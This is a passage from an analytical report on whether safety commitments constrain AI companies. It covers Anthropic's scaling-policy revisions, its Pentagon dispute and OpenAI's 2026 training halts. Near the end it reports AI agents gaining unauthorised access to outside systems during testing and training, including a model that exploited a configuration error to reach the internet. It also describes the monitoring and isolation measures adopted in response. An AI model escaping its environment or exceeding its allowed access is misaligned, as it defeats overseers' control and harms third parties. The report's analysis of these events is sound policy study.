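The comparison with Ben & Jerry's provides weaker evidence on whether guardians hurt their own mission. Both boards failed because others could bypass them. Unilever could transfer the rights, and OpenAI's employees could go to Microsoft. These failures could equally support giving guardians more power, or at least powers that others cannot bypass. It is also hard to say how much the board's intervention contributed to the loss of safety researchers, since some might have left anyway as the company became more commercial.

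The stakes also differ. Whether to sell ice cream in a disputed territory was a political question on which Unilever's customers disagreed, and a mistake cost money. An AI company's board can also cost investors money by wrongly stopping a model, but wrongly allowing a dangerous one could harm people who never invested. People who think such harm is likely and severe will accept an occasional intervention that loses money, while those who think it is remote will worry more about directors spending other people's money on a mission they interpret for themselves.

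Both assessments rely heavily on a single week at OpenAI, and they agree that the board had the legal power to act but could not make its decision last. The attorneys general were more successful in 2025, but they had an easier task. They were asking OpenAI to keep a structure it already had, which did not require anyone to dismiss its chief executive or withdraw a product.

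## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy with the approval of its own board, after consulting its trust, whereas OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure. Anthropic issued eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. In February 2026, it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, and several employees then argued about the change in public. Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, described at length how the old policy had affected the company's work, which insiders rarely do for a safety framework.

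### The promises of 2023

Anthropic built the 2023 policy from if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it", but promised to define that level by the time it reached ASL-3.

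Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its ability to train more powerful models outran its ability to provide the safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies, the company described its own policy as protocols "we are unilaterally adopting" and suggested that the commitment to pause was their most notable feature.

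In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had expected some of the later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. If this recollection is accurate, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause unless it had safeguards that it doubted it could build alone. A company could reasonably make that promise if it expected either to get help or to revise the promise.

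Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the general idea of such policies. METR's proposal included an escape clause for a careful company whose rivals rushed ahead. The company could continue once it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

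Under the 2023 text, which GovAI quotes, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help in the defence. In version 2, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any other developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

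The second exception would apply much more often than the first. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of matching Anthropic's safeguards at some threshold. The chance that at least one falls short is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

### Eight revisions

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists most of the changes. The table sorts the main ones by whether they reduced or increased Anthropic's freedom.

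| Version | Less freedom for Anthropic | More freedom for Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Six months between tests instead of three; wider exception for rivals' conduct; a model's ability to replicate itself no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for AI that helps states' weapons programmes | No promise to design the next level's tests in advance |
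| 2.2 (May 2025) | None | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular Risk Reports and a public Roadmap | No unilateral promise to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | None | Narrower definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
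| 3.3 (May 2026) | Threshold for new weapons covers any as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones | The AI must replace a rare specialist, not just help significantly |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff; AI research threshold narrowed again |

The constraint hypothesis predicts that some revisions will tighten a rule even when that hurts the company. Since 2025, the changes that tightened rules for Anthropic have mostly concerned what it must publish or who may inspect its work. The changes that loosened rules have mostly concerned what it must do before it trains or releases a model, where compliance burdens the company more.

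Anthropic made two of the loosening changes shortly before they mattered. At the end of March 2025, it dropped its promise to work out the next level's tests by the time it reached the current one. In May, the month it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic explained the first change by saying that dangerous capabilities did not come neatly grouped in levels. It explained the second by saying that ASL-3 was meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, than through theft by the few employees who could manage it. These arguments are sensible, but the changes also spared Anthropic work that it would otherwise have had to do at about that time.

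### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises unilaterally to maintain its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

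Anthropic's plan and its recommendation differ most for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic itself plans to do security research, keep detailed logs of its development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish reports with outside review. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its AI will not cause a catastrophe, even if top-tier states or the developer's own chief executive try to misuse it. This would probably require security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

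GovAI points out that Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the new policy without explaining why. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic grades in public and describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to make goals easier just because it cannot meet them. By April 2, 2026, less than six weeks after the policy took effect, it had met two of the goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, and Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

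In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it concludes that the industry's overall risk is high, and continues partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument about rivals plays a major role, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Everyone who approves it therefore belongs to Anthropic or its trust.

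Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument for safety, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. Because the lead shrinks during a delay, a company four months ahead would have to wait less than four months. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then do at least as well.

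In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of intent rather than a rule, so it is hard to tell whether the policy caused any later pause.

### What the old policy changed

Karnofsky believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks used to get help with chemical and biological weapons. He says researchers worked on the company's classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to.

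Much of the difficulty was getting people across a large company to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decide on exemption requests, and make sure that partners selling Anthropic's models ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. They knew from the policy that the company's leaders had publicly adopted the goal, so anyone who got in its way could expect objections and perhaps a call from a superior.

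Anthropic's published report on its ASL-3 safeguards had a similar effect. Karnofsky recalls that when staff proposed weakening a protection, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The constraint hypothesis predicts such conversations, although Karnofsky recalled them as part of an argument about the policy.

Anthropic also credits the policy with stronger safeguards and notes that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. This makes it less certain what Anthropic would have done without the policy. It might have built classifiers anyway, since some rivals did, or those rivals might have built theirs because Anthropic had gone first.

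The policy had mixed effects on security. It led to a concerted effort to protect model weights, including limits on how much data can leave Anthropic's systems, which make it slow to copy something as large as a model. Karnofsky thinks the extra security staff and capacity were worthwhile, but he worries that the focus on weights distracted from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. Employees also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop a skilled colleague with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a standard that Anthropic could probably have met without the new controls.

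Karnofsky is also unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received. A commitment that directs people to the wrong task can therefore constrain a company without making it safer. In the cost model, this is evidence about safeguards of moderate cost. He attributes most of the policy's effect to staff knowing that the company's leaders had publicly declared and supported the goal, rather than to the threat of a pause.

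### Pressure on the judgement of fact

Karnofsky describes a worse problem than wasted effort at the levels above ASL-3, where he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger those levels, or that the safeguards would be ready. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years its models would cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic, so a finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

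A strict rule can have this effect even on honest, unbiased people. Suppose evaluators think there is a probability x that a model has crossed a threshold. Wrongly announcing a crossing causes a loss of K, and wrongly denying one causes a loss of D. To minimise the expected loss, they should announce a crossing when x is greater than K/(K + D).

Suppose D is 90, in invented units. If a crossing requires only a better classifier, which costs 10, the evaluators should announce it once they think it is 10% likely. If it requires a pause, which costs 810, they should wait until they think it is 90% likely. With the same evidence and the same danger, the stricter rule makes them much less likely to report a crossing. Motivated reasoning would also lower their estimate of x, making a report even less likely.

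The effect is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. Slower studies, including a trial in a real laboratory, have not settled the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

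When Anthropic faced this ambiguity in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. That counts in its favour, but it also considered the burden of the safeguards reasonable, and the evaluators in the example are cautious when caution requires little sacrifice. An ambiguous result at a threshold that required a pause would have been a harder test.

Anthropic came close to triggering a less demanding rule. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold, along with the duty it triggered to make a case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic gained little from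 the removal, because the duty would not have forced a pause and the company was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models.

Anthropic has since made the remaining threshold, for models able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", harder to reach. In April 2026 it specified that the overall rate of progress had to double, rather than the productivity of researchers. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to reach the threshold. In July Anthropic added that a steady or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Under the July text, a model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

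Anthropic says these definitions better express its aim of detecting runaway acceleration, and it may be right. But the belief hypothesis predicts that a company will sincerely make a series of clarifications that all favour it, and both of these do. By contrast, the change it made in May to the threshold for new biological weapons went partly against its interests.

A company can reduce the pressure on its evaluators by attaching milder consequences to a finding, or by giving the judgement to someone who does not bear the consequences. In version 3.0 Anthropic mostly did the first, since it can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is high without anyone having to stop. But a finding may then no longer alarm anyone. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

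Anthropic was slower to let outsiders make the judgement. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky explains that reviewers would see highly sensitive information and could damage the company with an unreasonable verdict that it could not easily rebut in public. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. These are real difficulties, but in the meantime the company still judges its own models.

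Karnofsky's testimony should be discounted somewhat because he works for Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and led the revision that his account supports. He says that the old rule distorted risk assessments, which would be a reason to drop it, and that public goals motivated staff without the threat of a pause, which would be a reason to trust the Roadmap. His assurance about the company's decisions is also weak evidence because people can badly underestimate a bias they know they have, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment did.

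His report of the pressure itself is more credible, because it embarrasses his employer and gives critics grounds to doubt the company's past findings, and he could have argued for the revision without mentioning the pressure.

### Was the promise always conditional?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn. GovAI notes that the escape clause had made all the old commitments conditional in principle. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The table applies three versions of the policy to the same situations, assuming a model capable enough to trigger the strictest safeguards planned in each version.

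| Situation | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone | Safeguards or a pause | Safeguards or a pause | A strong safety argument or a delay, while the lead lasts |
| Rivals are close, and their safeguards are unknown | Safeguards or a pause | Safeguards or a pause | No delay required |
| One rival is about to cross the threshold without safeguards | Safeguards or a pause, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No delay required |
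| All rivals have strong safeguards | Safeguards or a pause | Safeguards or a pause | Match the rivals or delay |

The promise always had an exception, but in 2023 only an emergency would have released Anthropic, so it is misleading to say that the promise was always conditional on what rivals did. That claim is partly true for 2024 and 2025, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the promise without mentioning competitors.

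The best evidence against the claim is Anthropic's 2026 introduction to version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic wrote there that the previous policy had committed it to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and it presented the new approach as a change from this.

The second row of the table is probably the most common situation, since companies rarely know what safeguards their rivals have. Anthropic itself expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. When Anthropic lacked information about rivals, the strict requirement still applied under version 2, but under version 3.0 Anthropic does not have to delay. Mowshowitz makes the related point that Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first, whereas the old exception excused it for following another company.

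Every version of the policy allowed Anthropic to revise it, and a promise that its maker can rewrite at will is a weak one. But Karnofsky began pushing for this revision in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and found the process long and difficult. R in the cost model was therefore well above zero, even inside the company.

### The case for revising and the charge of broken promises

Karnofsky mainly argues that people who write rigid commitments have to predict a fast-changing future, and usually do it badly. He says that when a safeguard seems unreasonable, staff comply with its letter and ignore its purpose, and that people turn against safety work in general if safety rules are very burdensome and bring little benefit. He also thinks goals motivate people only if they are achievable, as a runner does better trying to beat her own record than the world record.

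He doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would have helped. There may be a long period in which the company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. He expects that if it paused then, it would look alarmist, and competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone could define those circumstances in advance.

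Critics asked why Anthropic didn't keep the old text until it needed the exception. Karnofsky answers that employees would have had two incompatible sets of goals. He also thinks that invoking the exception at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. GovAI argues that keeping the promise and relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding.

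Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, objects to how Anthropic's employees had described the policy. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that it was a binding commitment. Some said that Anthropic aimed to protect its models from state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. Habryka had been asking because he suspected Anthropic of breaking a different promise, about advancing AI capabilities, and employees pointed to the policy as the firmer commitment. He says that Karnofsky was an exception and had always been clear and consistent with him.

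This is one man's memory of private conversations, but it has some support. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the promise. Hubinger later said he had been describing where the lines were, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. His colleague Drake Thomas conceded that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than version 3.0 does. Thomas called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. Karnofsky suspects such complaints have some truth to them, but was surprised by how few people specified who had promised what and who had relied on it.

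Habryka and Mowshowitz do not think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and believes Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both hold that a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should still face consequences for having made it, especially if it benefited from the promise in the meantime. They believe the promise helped Anthropic answer critics and recruit people who worried about AI. Thomas agrees that it played some role in recruitment.

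Mowshowitz also sees a circularity in Karnofsky's position. Karnofsky complains that people treated the policy as sacred and any loosening of it as dishonourable. But nobody could sue over the policy, so it was enforced mostly by the prospect of that reaction. If critics judged each revision only on its merits, as Karnofsky would prefer, a company could withdraw any promise whenever it had a plausible argument for doing so. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should say it is "intending" to do things, not that it is committed to them.

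GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, reacted negatively at first but became more favourable as they studied the change. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, so they saw less of a loss than others did. They also preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep. They value the Risk Reports, but they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because doing so will now damage its reputation less. They say Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals. If no company can realistically stop alone, they argue, Anthropic should also be pressing harder for regulation.

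That last criticism applies one test for telling rationalisation from sound reasoning, whether a company follows its stated reason when doing so is inconvenient. Karnofsky does better on another test, whether the reason came before the interest. In 2023, more than a year before he joined Anthropic full-time, he favoured exceptions based on rivals' conduct, although he already had a family connection to the company.

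The same cannot be said of employees who once told Habryka that the policy bound them and who now support the revision. They may have changed their minds for good reasons or convenient ones. Or few people may have changed their minds, and influence over the policy may have passed from those who saw it as binding to someone who never had. Outsiders would see the company reverse itself in either case.

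Karnofsky now believes that no leading AI company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He helped invent such policies, so his view is strong evidence that they won't hold when they require a very large sacrifice. Mowshowitz expects much the same of Anthropic, but has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever makes a significant sacrifice by pausing for a long time.

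### Exceptions that depend on one another

GovAI counted 11 other companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and worried that some would copy Anthropic's weaker promises but not its new reports. The *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic is not the only developer to have loosened its pledge to pause, and that some pledges now depend on what competitors do.

Such an exception is harmless while everyone else keeps their promises. But if five developers each promise safeguards unless a rival goes ahead without them, one defector releases the other four. Even a false belief that someone is about to defect could be enough, because the first company to act on it would drop its own safeguards and release the rest. Each company also judges for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are adequate, and it saves money if it decides they are not.

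METR's original proposal partly addressed this by requiring a company that used the exception to declare its own work unsafe. Few executives would want to tell a regulator that, so they would have a reason to look hard for alternatives first. Anthropic kept a milder form of the requirement. In its Risk Reports, it must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small next to that of other developers' models.

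## Military contracts and training pauses: decisions that carried a cost

In 2026, AI companies gave up a military contract, weeks of model training and a planned product release. Such decisions are better evidence than an audit of whether commitments constrain companies. They also test Karnofsky's view that no leading developer will slow down significantly because of its safety policy. But each decision had several possible causes, and a written commitment was at most one of them.

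### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude under a usage policy written for government customers. In a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the department insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

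In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to provide full access. TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* reports that he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused. That Friday, Hegseth announced he was ordering the designation, and President Trump announced the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems.

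Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) explained why the company kept refusing to allow two uses of its models. Anthropic did not think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It also said that, as far as it knew, these two exceptions had never affected a government mission. If so, Anthropic was not turning away work it already had, and its losses from refusing came almost entirely from the government's response.

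Anthropic tried to limit the dispute. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive offered to provide Claude to the department at nominal cost until it had moved to other suppliers. He also apologised for the tone of an internal post leaked to the press.

### What the refusal cost

The lost contract was small for Anthropic, worth about a quarter of 1% of the $81 billion that, according to WPXI, the company raised in its stock market listing that November. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the other business it lost.

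The danger looked much greater in February. Hegseth had implied that companies doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell to the military and also supply Anthropic with computing power, so Anthropic could have lost the means to train and run its models. Anthropic answered that Hegseth had no legal power to require this. When Amodei refused, he did not yet know that the formal letter of March 4 would cover only work done directly under the department's contracts.

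Suppose a company worth $500 billion sees a 1% chance that such a threat will cost it a tenth of its value. Its expected loss is $500 million, two and a half times the value of the contract. These figures are invented, but they show why the risk Anthropic accepted measures its sacrifice better than the loss it eventually suffered.

### The courts and the position now

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation made under the narrower military procurement law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no articulable reason to think it would sabotage its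 model.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that intentions were irrelevant. Anthropic had admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

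Under the majority's reasoning, effective commitments are riskier for a supplier. The department has little to fear from a restriction that exists only in a policy document, but one trained into the model can stop a military task. In the cost model, C, the cost of keeping a promise, would then be highest for the promises a company has worked hardest to make effective.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending two days later. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought the full court would probably grant the request, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

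Until that changes, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to move all classified work to other models by that month. The rest of the federal government can still buy from Anthropic. On December 1, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for the US government.

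### OpenAI's agreement and Google's withdrawn pledge

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. On July 8, OpenAI published its principles for national security work. In them, the company says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons systems or make high-stakes automated decisions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. OpenAI's stated contract terms therefore include both of the limits for which the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, plus a third.

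OpenAI's limits may be weaker than they look. A ban on using a model to "direct" autonomous weapons could still allow a model to pick targets for a weapon that other software controls. The companies may also have agreed to different ways of settling disputes. The appeals court was more worried about Anthropic's control over Claude than about the content of the two bans, and a contract that let the department decide what counts as mass surveillance would remove that worry. In its principles, OpenAI describes the role of companies as helping to inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone".

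The other possibility is that the department would have tolerated Anthropic's limits from a more discreet company. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic was punished for its public criticism supports this. In that case, OpenAI could keep similar limits without losing much, and its agreement is evidence neither that it conceded nor that its commitments constrained it, since the department had accepted the limits and nobody was pressing OpenAI to drop them.

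In February 2025, Google removed its pledges against using AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It had published them in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together.

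Employees' anger explains Google's 2018 decision better than any written rule does, because Google made its pledge afterwards. The pledge may have kept Google out of other contracts while it lasted. But Google could delete it without anyone else's consent, and once military work had become more attractive and employees less able to prevent it, the drawbacks of revising the pledge (R) were small enough to accept.

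### Why the companies behaved differently

In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the corporate governance scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI to legal structure. They argue that since its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI has served mainly to earn income for its charitable parent, which has promised $25 billion for health programmes, disease research and similar causes. OpenAI can therefore present a Pentagon contract as a way to fund charity. Anthropic has no charity to fund and has to justify each contract by its mission of developing AI safely.

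The theory is right that the companies had different arguments available to them, but it does not show that either board used those arguments. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's trust took part in the decision. Eldar and Ørberg also wrote in April, before OpenAI published its limits. If those limits are as strong as they sound, the companies differed less in the uses they would allow than in how they dealt with the department, and their legal forms do not explain that difference.

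Written rules explain part of what Anthropic did. Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO Stands Firm Against Pentagon AI Demands* quotes Amodei as saying the two uses had "never been included in our contracts". The department therefore had to ask Anthropic to remove a restriction, and Anthropic had to openly agree or refuse. If the contract hadn't covered these uses, the department could have started using Claude for surveillance without asking, and Anthropic might have found out much later or not at all.

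But Anthropic says it gave up all its usage restrictions except two, though as a litigant it has an interest in seeming accommodating. The restrictions it gave up were in the same kind of document as the two it kept, so being written down was not enough to preserve them. Amodei defended the remaining two by appealing to reliability and rights, and did not say that company policy required him to keep them. Even without a usage policy, the same leaders would probably have refused to sign a contract that explicitly allowed both of the uses they prohibit.

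Once Amodei had refused in public, backing down would also have become harder. Anthropic announced that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and a reversal a week later would have humiliated it before its employees and customers. Concern for employees who had joined because of the company's mission may have influenced the decision even if nobody threatened to leave. Most customers had little to lose, because the designation did not affect their use of Claude. Anthropic thanked users and the public for their support, so the refusal may have improved its reputation with some customers, though the company could hardly have counted on that in February.

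Three companies are too few to separate the effect of leaders from that of legal form or staff. Still, the timing is better explained by leaders' convictions than by a bid for publicity. Anthropic had held to the two limits through months of negotiations, and Amodei accepted a serious risk when he could have taken a compromise much like the one OpenAI says it has.

### OpenAI's pause in August

The 2026 pauses followed disclosures by several developers that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during testing or training. OpenAI first barred its most advanced models from any job in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume.

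OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes two larger halts. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores for its performance on tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

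Meanwhile, on August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Astra had not been involved in the incident. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls for stronger safeguards for models that reach the critical threshold, during development as well as before release. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

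OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra and suspended any work that did not comply. A significant number of workloads were still suspended on August 18. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays".

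This is the clearest case in which a safety framework seems to have changed a developer's conduct. Wanting to prevent another breach explains the general pause, but not why OpenAI singled out a model that played no part in the breach. The new monitoring rule and the finding about Astra have the same date. OpenAI also acted while the evidence was ambiguous, despite the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic to find that a model had not crossed a threshold.

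OpenAI would have had reasons to isolate Astra even without a framework, since its own infrastructure was an obvious target for a model that could break into well-defended systems. Reaching the threshold also did not do the company serious harm. On September 1, in the same post that confirmed Astra as Critical, OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The example about evaluators in the previous section suggests that people more readily admit a threshold has been crossed when they expect to meet the resulting requirements within weeks.

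The two-week pause has a weaker connection to the framework. OpenAI said the signs it was seeing called for an approach beyond the framework, which it planned to rewrite. Altman cited an older, vaguer promise that the company "would take action" if capabilities outran safety work. An executive can use a promise that vague to explain almost any pause, or ignore it for years.

OpenAI denied that its measures were simply a reaction to its agents' breach of systems at the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions other pressures on OpenAI, which was preparing for a stock market listing and, like Anthropic, faced a voluntary federal review of its models. Several senior safety staff had also recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems.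 Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and thought that more researchers would have left without it.

Freedman's explanation doesn't rule out that the commitment had some effect. If researchers joined because OpenAI promised to put safety first, and the company paused so that they wouldn't resign, then the promise contributed to the pause. It added nothing if they would have objected to careless training even at a company that had made no such promise.

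### The September halt and the shelved release

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The halt lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), and ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes moving this work to environments without internet access and having the company's strongest models attack the new barriers.

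The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in those attacks, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own defences before resuming training. It had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July.

Legal risk was probably reason enough for OpenAI to halt training in September, even without a charter. If the company had kept training a model after a known escape and the model had seriously harmed a third party, OpenAI would have found it very difficult to defend itself in court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on November 16, in a suit the company called unfair. The suit came too late to have caused the halt, but it shows that the legal risk was real.

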